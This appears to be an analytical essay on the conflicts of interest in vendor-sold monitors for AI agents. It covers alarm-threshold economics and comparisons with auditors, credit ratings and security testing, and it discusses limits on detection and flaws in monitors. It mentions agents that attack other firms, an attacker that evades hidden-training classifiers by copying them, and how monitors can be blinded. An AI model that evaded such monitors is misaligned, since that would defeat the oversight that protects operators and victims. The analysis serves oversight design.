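The monitor raises about 10,100 alarms a day, of which 99, or about 1 per cent, are real. Harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by about 100,000 to 1, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms, as it does with the classifiers that look for hidden training. Statisticians call the share of harmful actions the base rate, and people who hear "99 per cent" tend to forget it.

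If a person spent five minutes on each alarm, the operator would need about 105 reviewers working eight-hour shifts every day. Stopping the agent at every alarm instead would interrupt harmless work 10,000 times. Someone has to choose a threshold, the probability of harm above which the monitor steps in.

### Where an operator and a seller would set the threshold

Let *p* be the probability that a flagged action is harmful. A missed breach costs *L*, and a needless stop costs *C*. Stopping the agent wastes *C* if the action was harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. Letting the action through costs *L* if it was harmful, so its expected cost is *pL*. Someone who pays both costs should stop the agent when

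*(1 − p)C < pL*, which is the same as *p > C/(C + L)*.

If a breach costs $1,000,000 and a needless stop costs $1,000, the threshold for stopping the agent is a breach probability of 1,000/1,001,000, or about 0.1 per cent. Stopping the agent can be worthwhile even when the action is almost certainly harmless, because a breach costs a thousand times as much as a needless stop.

The seller may weigh these costs differently. When a monitor wrongly stops the shop's agent, the shop knows which product to blame and may not renew the contract. When the monitor misses a breach, most of the loss falls on the shop, its customers or another firm, and nobody may connect it to the monitor. Suppose the seller bears all of *C* but only 1 per cent of *L*, or $10,000. Its threshold becomes 1,000/11,000, or about 9.1 per cent, 91 times as high as the first one.

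A seller can also gain from alarms. It might charge for each investigation, or each alarm might send work to a larger AI model that runs on its chips. If the seller pays both costs in full but gains *b* from every stop, justified or not, the expected cost of stopping falls to (1 − *p*)*C* − *b*, and the threshold becomes

*(C − b)/(C + L)*.

With a gain of $600, the threshold is about 0.04 per cent, so this seller would stop agents more often than the operator should want.

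The table shows the effect of these differences on the day's 10,099 alarms, divided into three groups by how suspicious the monitor rates them. The last three columns show what the monitor would do at each threshold.

| Suspicion | Alarms | Harmful | Chance of harm | Pays both costs (0.1%) | Pays 1% of breaches (9.1%) | Gains $600 a stop (0.04%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 180 | 80 | 44% | Stop | Stop | Stop |
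| Medium | 915 | 15 | 1.6% | Stop | Let through | Stop |
| Low | 9,004 | 4 | 0.044% | Let through | Let through | Stop |

At the operator's threshold, the monitor misses 5 harmful actions and makes 1,000 needless stops, which cost $6 million a day. At the threshold chosen by the seller that pays for only 1 per cent of breaches, it would miss 20 harmful actions and make 100 needless stops. These would cost $20.1 million a day, nearly all of it paid by other people. At the threshold chosen by the seller that profits from alarms, it would miss only one harmful action but make 10,000 needless stops, at a cost of $11 million a day. No company could survive losses this large, so only the proportions matter.

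The monitor can therefore be biased in either direction, depending on how the seller earns its money. In the example, the 100 harmful actions would cost $100 million a day without any monitor. Even the worst of the three settings prevents about four-fifths of that loss, so a buyer with no better option should still take the biased monitor.

For Nvidia, the pressure towards too few alarms is probably stronger. If each alarm sent $10 worth of work to a larger model and Nvidia kept all $10, the alarm threshold would move only from 0.0999 to 0.0989 per cent, a change too small for anyone to notice. A security company that sells monitoring by subscription might feel more pressure towards too many alarms, because customers may doubt the value of a monitor that never finds anything.

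The seller can choose the same threshold as the operator without paying the full cost of a breach. If it bore 1 per cent of both *L* and *C*, its threshold would still be 0.1 per cent. The bias comes from bearing a larger share of one cost than of the other.

### Accidents hurt the seller too

Nvidia's defenders can object that 1 per cent is far too low. A serious accident could frighten customers and lead to new laws, and few companies would lose more than Nvidia. One per cent of its quarterly data-centre revenue is about $1.1 billion. If a missed breach had even a one-in-a-thousand chance of reducing revenue by that much, the expected loss would be about $1.1 million, slightly more than the whole cost of the breach in the example. A seller in that position would choose a threshold at least as strict as the operator's. Owning Hugging Face would also give Nvidia a reason to choose a stricter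 threshold, at least for attacks on that platform.

This is a good reply, and it makes it hard to see how a deliberately weak monitor would make business sense. But a breach can only frighten customers if they hear about it, so Nvidia's fear of a slowdown gives it a reason to prefer that incidents stay private, as well as a reason to stop dangerous agents. The reply is therefore much more reassuring about what Sentry blocks than about what outsiders will learn from it. It also applies better to disasters than to small breaches, because a stolen customer list could ruin an online shop and still hardly affect the demand for AI chips.

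### Operators can set the threshold themselves

An operator who controls the threshold can correct the seller's choice, and most of OpenShell's written rules already work this way. To choose a threshold for the classifiers, the operator would need to know how many harmful actions the monitor catches and how many false alarms it raises at each setting, which a dial marked from "low" to "high" would not show. The operator would have to get those figures from the seller or from an independent test.

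The operator's interests can also distort the choice of threshold. When the shop's agent attacks the payment company, the payment company bears most of the loss. If the shop expects to pay only a tenth of the loss, its threshold is 1,000/101,000, or about 1 per cent, which is about ten times what it would be if the shop paid for all of it. Letting the operator set the threshold instead of the seller would be an improvement on 9.1 per cent, but the victims would still have no say.

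### Anyone can inspect open code

The alliance's main answer to questions of trust is openness, and it is a good one. Anyone who suspects that OpenShell treats some agents unfairly can read the code, and the licence lets a dissatisfied company copy the project and develop its own version. Ashley expects someone to do so if Nvidia lets OpenShell stagnate, which gives Nvidia a reason to maintain it.

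None of this applies to Sentry. Even with all of Sentry's code, a reader could find the threshold but not learn how well the classifiers work, because that depends on their weights and training examples. Someone would have to test them on a large collection of good and bad behaviour. The right to inspect code also does not guarantee that a competent person has inspected it. A small shop will not read OpenShell's code before installing it, so it relies on larger companies and researchers to do so.

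### Only the chip maker can build some monitors

Some monitors need access that only the chip's manufacturer can give. An outside company can put a probe on a power cable, but it cannot add a measuring circuit inside a finished processor or sign firmware with Nvidia's key. If buyers refused every monitor whose seller has a conflict of interest, they would lose these monitors, and the example of the 100 harmful actions suggests that the loss could be serious.

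However, this reply applies to only part of the monitor. Nvidia has to supply the DPU and the means of reading traffic and memory, but other companies can write the classifiers and choose the thresholds. Palo Alto Networks and others already build on BlueField, which shows that the work can be divided. A company that supplied the classifiers would have less reason than Nvidia to protect the reputation of agents, and it could compete on how much it catches.

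A security company whose monitor runs on BlueField would still depend on Nvidia for the processor, technical help and often customers who come through the partnership. If it found a serious flaw in BlueField, it would probably report the flaw to Nvidia, but it might hesitate to publish a comparison that made the platform look bad. Wiz did publish its finding about Nvidia's Container Toolkit, and it later joined Nvidia's alliance as one of the first partners.

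## Evidence from audits, bond ratings and security products

Nobody appears to have measured how a seller's income affects an AI monitor. But researchers and investigators have examined similar conflicts of interest in older industries, where pollution auditors, bond-rating agencies and security companies sell judgements or evidence to customers who may prefer good news.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

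Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants that are likely to pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit. Most of these plants choose and pay a private firm to do the audit. The rules bar a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator can strike off auditors who file false reports. But plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, and a proper one would cost around 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were presumably skipping the measurements.

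Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator. In 2009 and 2010, they put a random half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat under new rules. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, so the plant could not choose a lenient one. The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges then repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees, and the rest received as little as 35,000.

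The same colleges checked the ordinary audits by making surprise visits to a sample of plants under the old rules. The auditors had reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for soot and dust from boilers, but the colleges found that 59 per cent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, where they would pass without attracting attention.

| | Old rules | New rules |
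|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid the auditor | The plant | A central pool |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29 per cent | About 5 per cent |
| Soot and dust readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73 per cent | 39 per cent |
| The same, according to the colleges | 19 per cent | 14 per cent |

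The new rules therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules. That makes it hard to blame the false reports under the old rules on a few dishonest firms, since the same firms reported differently depending on who had hired them and who might check their work.

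Pollution itself fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). On one common measure of organic waste in water, the limit was 30 milligrams a litre, and plants whose waste water got no further treatment averaged 191. At those plants, the fall would be very roughly 43 milligrams, a real improvement that would still leave the average plant far over the limit. The share of readings within the limits barely changed. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because they had the most to fear. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit. The estimated fall also depends heavily on a few extremely dirty plants, and capping the top 1 per cent of readings roughly halves it.

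Every plant under the new rules got all the changes together, so the experiment cannot show which of them mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Auditors could pocket higher pay if nobody checked their work, and with checks alone, plants would still favour lenient auditors. One clue about the separate effects is that reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, but the researchers had not randomised that timing.

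An operator that buys a monitor for its own agents is much like the plant, and the seller is like the auditor, since it wants to keep the customer. Nvidia has a second motive, because it gains when customers run more agents. The experiment did not test this motive, since Gujarat's auditors did not also sell boilers to the plants. The experiment also had two advantages that a monitor may lack. A regulator received the reports and was willing to punish, and a college could measure the same chimney again ten days later, whereas an agent's harmful action may happen only once.

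### Bond ratings after issuers began to pay

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors once paid the American agencies for their ratings, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the issuers, the companies that sell the bonds. Standard and Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. For four years, an agency paid by issuers and one paid by investors rated many of the same bonds.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used this gap to find out whether S&P became more generous when its customers changed. They compared the two agencies' ratings of each bond before and after the switch:

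*change at S&P = (S&P − Moody's) after − (S&P − Moody's) before*

A boom or a recession should affect both agencies' ratings, so comparing them should mostly cancel out its effect. Before the switch, S&P rated bonds lower than Moody's did, but afterwards the difference disappeared.

Ratings rose by about a fifth of a category on average. In their summary of the study, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) estimated that this lowered the interest rate on a bond by about 0.1 percentage points, or $51,000 a year for the issuer. That was a useful but modest saving on a bond of roughly $50 million.

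Two findings count against the explanation that S&P raised its ratings because they had been too strict while investors were paying. First, S&P raised its ratings only for bonds where it had more to gain from pleasing the issuer, either because the expected fee was high or because the issuer was weak enough to care a lot about its rating. Second, *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann, 2011) found that companies with longer relationships with an agency had better ratings than similar companies but did not default less often.

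The pressure seems to act on individuals as well as whole agencies. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Griffin and Tang of how one agency rated complex debt packages. The agency's internal surveillance team judged the packages more accurately than its business-side team, and the difference between their judgements predicted later downgrades. Both teams worked for the same company, so a conflict of interest at the top need not corrupt every judgement below it.

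Ownership can matter too. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, studied Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, which together held about 23.5 per cent of Moody's between 2001 and 2010. Moody's rated the bonds of companies in which the two had important investments more favourably than S&P did, and the advantage grew with the size and length of the investment. This is perhaps the closest parallel to Nvidia in the research on ratings, since Nvidia sells a monitor and is also buying Hugging Face. The parallel is otherwise loose, because a rating agency sells opinions about products it does not make.

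### How far reputation limits the bias

A rating agency would soon lose its business if its ratings became meaningless, and several findings suggest that this restrains it from inflating them. S&P's ratings did not rise for bonds with little at stake, and the average increase, a fifth of a category, was modest. Mählmann found that investors demanded a discount on the bonds of companies with long agency relationships, so a flattering rating was worth less than it appeared. Duflo and colleagues also report some evidence that, even in Gujarat, auditors known for accuracy could charge more.

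*Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020), from the Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, goes further and concludes that charging issuers produces a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It notes that even among the mortgage-backed securities at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis, the higher-rated ones defaulted less often over ten years. This shows only that the agencies ranked the securities in the right order. If an agency had graded every security two steps too high, the order would have been the same, and investors would still have taken on more risk than they thought.

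Having investors pay for ratings doesn't remove the conflict of interest either. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors have to hold more capital against bonds with poor ratings, so they benefit when a risky, high-yielding bond gets a good rating. The conflict depends on what the payer wants from the judgement. An operator might want an accurate monitor for its own protection, but if an insurer or regulator began to reward clean records, that operator could come to prefer a monitor that missed problems.

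The effect of reputation also depends on people finding out about failures. Bond defaults are public, so anyone can compare them with the ratings. A monitor's misses often stay hidden, so reputation probably restrains its seller less than it restrains a rating agency.

### Microsoft's extra charge for logs

Microsoft is a closer match for Nvidia because it sells both a platform and tools for protecting it. In May 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government began reading email on Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. They used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in. They got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the American ambassador to China, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

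The State Department detected the 2023 intrusion into Microsoft Exchange Online on 15 June, before Microsoft had noticed it, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, which brought together officials and private experts, investigated major incidents for the US government. The department's security staff had written their own alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", which looked for unusual entries in a log of mailbox access. Microsoft provided that log only to customers who paid for a premium licence, and few if any of the other victims had one.

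The American government's cybersecurity agency later concluded that the hackers could not have avoided leaving traces in this log, so any victim that had bought it would have had the evidence. Microsoft had never collected the records for the other victims, so it could not supply them even when it switched on the premium logs without requiring a purchase. The Commerce Department was one of the victims that had not bought the log. Microsoft first told it that the hackers had got in on 21 June, but other records that Microsoft provided later showed access on 6 June, which the department could not have discovered from its own logs.

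Catching the hackers took more than paying for the log. The State Department had spent three years learning to write alerts like the one that caught them, and that alert had raised false alarms before. The Board heard that few organisations studied the log in any detail and that smaller ones would struggle to. So if Microsoft had given everyone the log from the start, more victims could have worked out what they had lost, but perhaps not many more would have discovered the break-in.

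The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. One cause was that Microsoft had not retired the stolen key in March 2021 as planned. It stopped replacing such keys altogether that year, after the manual process contributed to a large outage. Customers notice an outage at once, but they have no reason to complain about an old key until somebody steals it. The same imbalance could lead a seller to make its monitor less sensitive over time.

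Microsoft also controlled the public account of what had gone wrong. In September 2023 it published a likely explanation for the theft of the key, but soon realised that it had no evidence for a central part of it. It corrected the post only in March 2024, after the Board had repeatedly asked whether it would. The hackers had been out of the email accounts for months by then, but customers had been relying on a wrong explanation when deciding whether to trust the service. The Board disagreed with Microsoft's view that the errors were immaterial.

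The report called for an end to charging extra for detailed security logs. It also recommended that cloud companies provide records of all access to customers' business data at no extra cost and keep them for at least six months. It counted Microsoft among the companies that had charged for such logs "until recently", so Microsoft had changed its policy before the report came out. Microsoft made the change after an embarrassing breach.

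This case has no control group. The Board interviewed 20 organisations and reconstructed events, which is a much better way to find out what failed than why a company made a commercial decision. Microsoft might have charged for the logs mainly because storing them is expensive. Whatever the reason, only customers who paid for the logs had the evidence. The closest comparison is with Sentry, whose records are available only to customers with the right hardware.

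### Wyden's complaint and Microsoft's reply

Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon, thinks the problem extends beyond logs. In a letter to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, Wyden (2025) compared Microsoft to "an arsonist selling firefighting services to their victims". He argued that Microsoft ships insecure software and then earns billions of dollars selling security products to customers who can afford them, while its dominance leaves customers with no alternative.

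The main example is the 2024 ransomware attack on Ascension, an American hospital group. A contractor clicked on a malicious link in Microsoft's Bing search results. The hackers moved from the contractor's laptop to the server that manages Ascension's user accounts, then locked thousands of computers and stole the data of 5.6 million patients. They took over powerful accounts with a technique that exploits RC4, an encryption method from the 1980s that Windows still accepted by default. Wyden says his staff urged Microsoft in July 2024 to warn customers. Microsoft published a technical post that October and promised an update to disable RC4, but had not released it eleven months later.

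According to Claims Journal (2025), Microsoft replied that RC4 made up less than 0.1 per cent of its traffic and that it already discouraged customers from using it. The company said that disabling RC4 completely would break many customers' systems, so it was phasing RC4 out and would turn it off by default in some Windows products from the first quarter of 2026. The FTC confirmed that it had the letter but would not comment further.

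The figure of 0.1 per cent offers limited reassurance, because an attacker can exploit RC4 wherever Windows accepts it, even if honest users rarely need it. But the point about compatibility is reasonable, and it could explain the delay without any motive to sell security products. Wyden's letter shows that Microsoft profits from a market that weaknesses in its own products help to create, but showing that Microsoft left this weakness in place for that purpose would take internal documents or testimony.

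The complaint's point about defaults is more relevant to a chip maker. Customers could have switched RC4 off themselves, but most never did. The seller of a monitor has the same influence over every customer who leaves the settings alone, even if each setting can be changed. The comparison with an arsonist fits Nvidia badly, because most of the danger comes from agents built on other companies' models, and Nvidia did not cause the July breakout.

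### NSS Labs and the fight over testing

Customers who don't trust a seller's claims can look for an independent test, if someone is able to run one. NSS Labs, a testing company in Texas, rated security products as "Recommended", "Neutral" or "Caution" and didn't charge vendors to take part in its group tests. When it prepared to publish poor results for CrowdStrike's security product Falcon in 2017, CrowdStrike asked a court to block publication, but the judge refused. NSS Labs had continued its public tests with a copy of Falcon that it got through a reseller, according to Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'*.

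In September 2018 NSS Labs sued the vendors CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET, along with the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry body whose members include both vendors and testers. It accused them of conspiring to boycott its tests. According to TechTarget's *NSS Labs drops antitrust suit against AMTSO, Symantec and ESET*, NSS Labs alleged that some vendors' licences prevented it from buying their products for public testing. It also objected to a draft AMTSO standard that would have made testers tell vendors in advance how a test would work, which it likened to handing out the answers before an exam.

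In May 2019 NSS Labs settled with CrowdStrike, withdrew its 2017 test results, admitted that they were incomplete and apologised. In August a federal judge dismissed its claims against the other defendants, partly because NSS Labs had not shown how the alleged boycott harmed the market. Schwabe, the law firm that defended AMTSO, explains in *Ruling Dismisses Antitrust Claims Against AMTSO* that AMTSO's standard was voluntary and that having more vendors than testers in the organisation did not amount to coercion.

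TechTarget reported that NSS Labs then dropped the suit instead of amending it. But according to Wilson Sonsini (2019), which represented Symantec, NSS Labs filed an amended complaint in October, the defendants again asked the court to dismiss it, and NSS Labs withdrew on 3 December. NSS Labs (2019) said in its announcement that AMTSO had become fairer and more balanced and that vendors were working better with testers. No court decided whether the vendors had organised a boycott.

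CrowdStrike had a legitimate grievance about an incomplete test, and NSS Labs had also begun to soften its reports. In 2019 it hid the names of vendors with low scores, which its chief executive described as "promote, not demote". Buyers could still learn which products had done well, but could no longer tell a product that had failed from one that NSS Labs had not tested. Although vendors did not pay to take part, NSS Labs was not fully independent, because it still needed access to their products and could not easily afford a long fight with them.

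A laboratory that wanted to test Sentry would face some of the same difficulties, because it would need the right server and probably some help from Nvidia to configure it. No one has reported that Nvidia has tried to prevent such a test.

### The vendors that left MITRE's evaluations

MITRE, an American non-profit that does a lot of work for the government, has run a public test of security products since 2019. Each year it imitates the methods of real hacking groups, such as ransomware criminals, and records which steps each product detects. Participation is voluntary, and vendors pay for their own preparation. Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE's stresstest?* (2025) calls it a kind of open-book test, because MITRE announces the threat beforehand and vendors can adjust their products during the test.

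The number of participants has fallen sharply. MITRE changes the attackers every year, so the results in the table are not directly comparable, but Techzine's figures show an odd pattern.

| Year | Vendors taking part | Detection results |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 30 | 75 per cent on average |
| 2023 | 29 | 73 per cent on average |
| 2024 | 19 | Below 50 per cent for two-thirds of vendors |
| 2025 | 11 | Almost 100 per cent on average |

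An average can rise this way without any product getting better. If three products detect 95, 90 and 40 per cent of attacks, the average is 75. If the maker of the weakest one doesn't enter the test next year, the average becomes 92.5. A buyer who sees only the later result would think that security products in general are excellent.

Companies whose products had done well also withdrew. Microsoft left in June 2025, and SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks followed in September. Palo Alto Networks said in its statement that its product had detected every technique in the previous two rounds, and Microsoft had used its results in advertising as recently as December 2024. Fear of an embarrassing score therefore does not obviously explain the withdrawals, although a company with a perfect record has little to gain from another test and risks a worse result.

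The vendors gave nearly the same reason, that they wanted to put their staff and money into their products. SentinelOne (2025) praised MITRE's work in the same statement. Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, largely accepted the explanation in Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025). He said that the test took a lot of vendors' time, that MITRE had perhaps made it too hard that year, and that a forum in which vendors helped set the test's goals had lapsed. MITRE planned to revive the forum for 2026, which may bring vendors back but would also give them more influence over the test.

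Critics doubted that the test was worth saving in its current form. Igal Gofman, a director at CrowdStrike, which did take part in 2025, said it had turned into "vendor theater", with companies spending heavily on publicity instead of better security. According to Techzine, some vendors in 2024 set their products to raise an alert for all kinds of harmless activity, which improved their detection results but would have overwhelmed a real security team with false alarms. MITRE had begun counting alerts that year, which should have discouraged this. An analyst quoted by SecurityWeek still warned in 2025 that a vendor boasting of 100 per cent had probably used unrealistic settings, published only the flattering parts of its results, or both.

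The trick has the opposite effect to customers' complaints, which tend to make monitors less sensitive. A test that rewards detections gives the seller a reason to make its monitor more sensitive, so the tested product could behave quite differently from the one customers run. The resemblance to Nvidia's market is strong here because some of the same companies are in both. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks both run agent-safety software on Nvidia's hardware.

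### What the four cases share

In all four cases, the party being checked could influence what outsiders learned without tampering with a measurement, because it controlled something the check depended on. Plants could switch auditors, bond issuers could switch rating agencies, and vendors could decline to be tested. Microsoft held the logs of a break-in made possible by a key it had lost.

Gujarat's auditors routinely understated pollution under the old rules, whereas S&P raised its ratings only where it had more to gain. A monitor with a bias like S&P's could catch many harmful actions and still be unreliable in the cases that matter most to its seller, so a good overall record would not rule out such a bias.

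In the two cases with the best measurements, researchers found the bias by comparing the results of two visits to the same chimney, or two agencies' ratings of the same bond. The State Department found the break-in by writing its own alert instead of waiting for Microsoft's. An operator with only one monitor cannot check its results against those of another.

The evidence is uneven. Only the Gujarat study was a randomised experiment. The research on bond ratings uses a well-chosen historical comparison, while in the histories of Microsoft, NSS Labs and MITRE, the effect of money cannot be separated from that of ordinary mistakes, legal risk or lack of staff. People also tend to study markets where something has gone wrong, so these cases provide little evidence of how often sellers with a conflict of interest do honest work.

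None of the cases involved an AI monitor, so their percentages are not reliable estimates for Sentry. Gujarat's auditors could make up a reading without measuring anything, whereas Sentry takes its readings automatically, so any bias is more likely to come from what its classifiers count as suspicious.

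## How attackers and defenders adapt to each other

Attackers change their methods once a security product starts to catch them, so a monitor can be honestly sold and well made when an operator buys it and still miss many attacks a year later. By contrast, engineering colleges in Gujarat could check an auditor's reading by measuring the same chimney again, because smoke does not change in response to a better probe.

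Security specialists call this process cat and mouse. A company deploys a defence, and attackers learn what it misses. The company learns of the gap, often from a victim, and issues an update, which the attackers then study. Each round also changes the resources each side needs to continue.

### The example of antivirus software

In the late 1980s, the first commercial antivirus programs searched files for signatures, short sequences of bytes that analysts had copied from known viruses. A signature took little work to produce and rarely matched a harmless file, but an analyst could write one only after someone had found the virus. Virus writers began to vary their programs and later automated the variation, so each signature detected fewer copies.

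Antivirus companies responded with looser patterns that matched whole families of viruses, and later with software that monitored what programs did while they ran. These methods caught some viruses that no analyst had seen, but they gave customers more false alarms and slower computers. Updates went from disks in the post every month or so to downloads several times a day. Customers paid for them by subscription, which gave the companies an income for as long as the threat lasted.

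How much the contest weakens a defence depends on the relative speed of the two sides. Suppose opponents take *a* days to find a gap in each new version, and the defender then takes *d* days to notice the gap and close it. Over many rounds, the share of time in which opponents have a usable gap is

*d/(a + d)*

The figures below are invented.

| Who has become faster | Days to find a gap (*a*) | Days to close it (*d*) | Share of time with a usable gap |
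|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 90 | 10 | 10 per cent |
| Attackers only | 10 | 10 | 50 per cent |
| Both sides | 10 | 1 | 9 per cent |

If AI speeds up attackers and defenders about equally, it doesn't necessarily favour attackers. But defenders have to notice a gap before they can close it, and writing updates faster doesn't help them notice it.

### Why no detector can be perfect

*Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) showed that better software cannot end the contest between attackers and defenders. Cohen had recently given the first formal definition of a computer virus, as a program that infects other programs by inserting a copy of itself, possibly altered.

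Suppose a company sells a detector, *D*, that examines any program and always gives the correct verdict, "virus" or "clean". Someone else writes a program, *X*, that contains a copy of *D* and starts by running it on *X*. *X* then shuts down if the verdict is "virus" and infects other programs if the verdict is "clean".

| *D*'s verdict on *X* | What *X* does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Virus" | Shuts down without infecting anything | False alarm |
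| "Clean" | Infects other programs | Missed virus |
| None, because *D* never finishes | Waits forever | No verdict |

*D* therefore fails on at least one program, whatever its design. The proof does not depend on the speed of the computer or the skill of the detector's makers, so a detector built on a powerful AI model has the same limit. The proof also covers other kinds of harm. For example, if *X* deletes customer records instead of infecting programs, the same steps rule out a perfect detector of programs that delete customer records.

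Monitoring behaviour has the same problem. Cohen gave the example of a compiler, which turns a programmer's code into a program that runs. A compiler can legitimately produce a new version of itself, and only certain inputs would make it do so harmfully. A monitor would again need a perfect detector to recognise all of those inputs.

But the proof does not show how often a detector will fail. A product could misjudge *X* and a few programs like it while catching nearly every virus in circulation. A detector can avoid misses entirely by flagging every program it cannot show to be harmless, if its owner tolerates enough false alarms. Cohen suggested a compromise in which the system reports events that are rare in normal use. An attacker who knew the threshold could stay below it, but would have to work more slowly.

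In 2000, David Chess and Steve White of IBM published a proof that undetectable viruses exist. For some viruses that change as they spread, every detector makes errors, even one designed for that virus alone. Cohen had therefore been slightly too hopeful in believing that some scheme could detect any particular virus. 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) covers both this proof and the 1984 one.

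Strict limits on what a program may do avoid the difficulty, because nobody has to predict what *X* will do. If a sandbox prevents programs from altering other programs, *X* cannot spread, however it is classified. In the original virus paper, Cohen (1984) concluded that a system could resist viruses only by restricting how far information travels between users, by allowing no sharing at all, or by refusing to run arbitrary programs. Only the first seemed practical, and today's sandboxes do roughly that.

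Nvidia's policy prover can give definite answers because it examines written rules, which are much simpler than programs. No prover could do the same for every script an agent might write.

The attacker who paused hidden training in Rahman and Tajdari's experiments used much the same trick as Program *X*. The trick required a copy of the classifier, so keeping classifiers secret has some value, although it also makes honest testers' work harder. Publishing a strict rule weakens it much less, because an agent that reads OpenShell's code and learns that it cannot upload files is still unable to upload them.

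### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Attackers and defenders both now use AI to look for vulnerabilities, software flaws that can let an attacker in. In mid-November, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026), an article on the French site Clubic, reported figures from the security company VulnCheck. More than 100,000 new vulnerabilities had entered the public record since January, over twice the total for 2025, and researchers had found most of them with the help of AI. Attackers had exploited 1,363 of the new vulnerabilities, or about 1.4 per cent, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). That share has held steady, so the number of exploited vulnerabilities has about doubled along with the total.

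The rise in recorded flaws probably exaggerates the growth in danger. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) attributes part of the rise to organisations clearing backlogs of unregistered flaws. According to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, more organisations may also now be registering flaws, so it does not divide the number exploited by the number recorded. The 1.4 per cent is therefore only a rough guide.

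The speed of attacks is better evidence that the cycle has quickened. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) found that the median time between a flaw's publication and its appearance on VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Some attackers are much faster. In November VulnCheck set up decoy copies of OpenEMR, a medical records program. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reported that attackers began exploiting five new flaws within 24 hours of the flaws receiving their official numbers.

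A patch can help attackers by revealing the flaw it fixes. Google's researchers found that hackers are getting better at using AI to learn about flaws this way, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. A customer who has not installed the patch may then be in more danger than before its release.

Repairs are also slow, as Anthropic's Project Glasswing shows. The project uses Anthropic's models to search widely used open-source software for flaws, and the company publishes the results in a ledger. By 2 November the models had produced 37,966 findings. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported that the ledger marked 217 as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers.

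Anthropic (2026) gives a higher figure of 629 fixes. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that this includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. That is still only about one in eight of the 5,087 findings Anthropic counts as reported. Most of the 37,966 findings are also unconfirmed. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and judged 6,009 to be real.

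The gap between findings and fixes is widening. In the eight weeks to 2 November, the models added 11,813 findings while the ledger gained 15 fixes, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and chose a harsh headline, but its counts agree with Anthropic's.

Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) attributes the problem to a shortage of people to check what the models find. Sending maintainers unchecked reports only shifts the work of checking to them. The maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, found that 19 of 34 such reports described no vulnerability.

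AI models can also write patches, though not yet reliably. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious flaws. Few of the patches closed every known route of attack without changing how the program behaved. Newer models may do better.

An operator's servers are therefore likely to contain flaws that have been found but not fixed. This is a good reason to buy a monitor, because one that blocks unapproved connections can limit a break-in through a flaw that has no patch yet.

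### Monitors have flaws too

The monitor is also software, and Anthropic's models have found flaws in several security products. Anthropic lists three in ClamAV, an antivirus scanner, and two in Suricata, which inspects network traffic, all rated high severity. It also lists flaws in Firecracker and runc, which many companies use to keep workloads apart. In 2025, Wiz disclosed a similar flaw, which Kerravala described as critical, in Nvidia's container software.

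Attackers have good reason to target monitors. A monitor usually has wide access to the machine, and it has to open whatever the attacker sends. Sentry's proxy, for example, decrypts and reads the messages between an agent and its model, so a flaw in the code that reads them could give the agent a way into the DPU.

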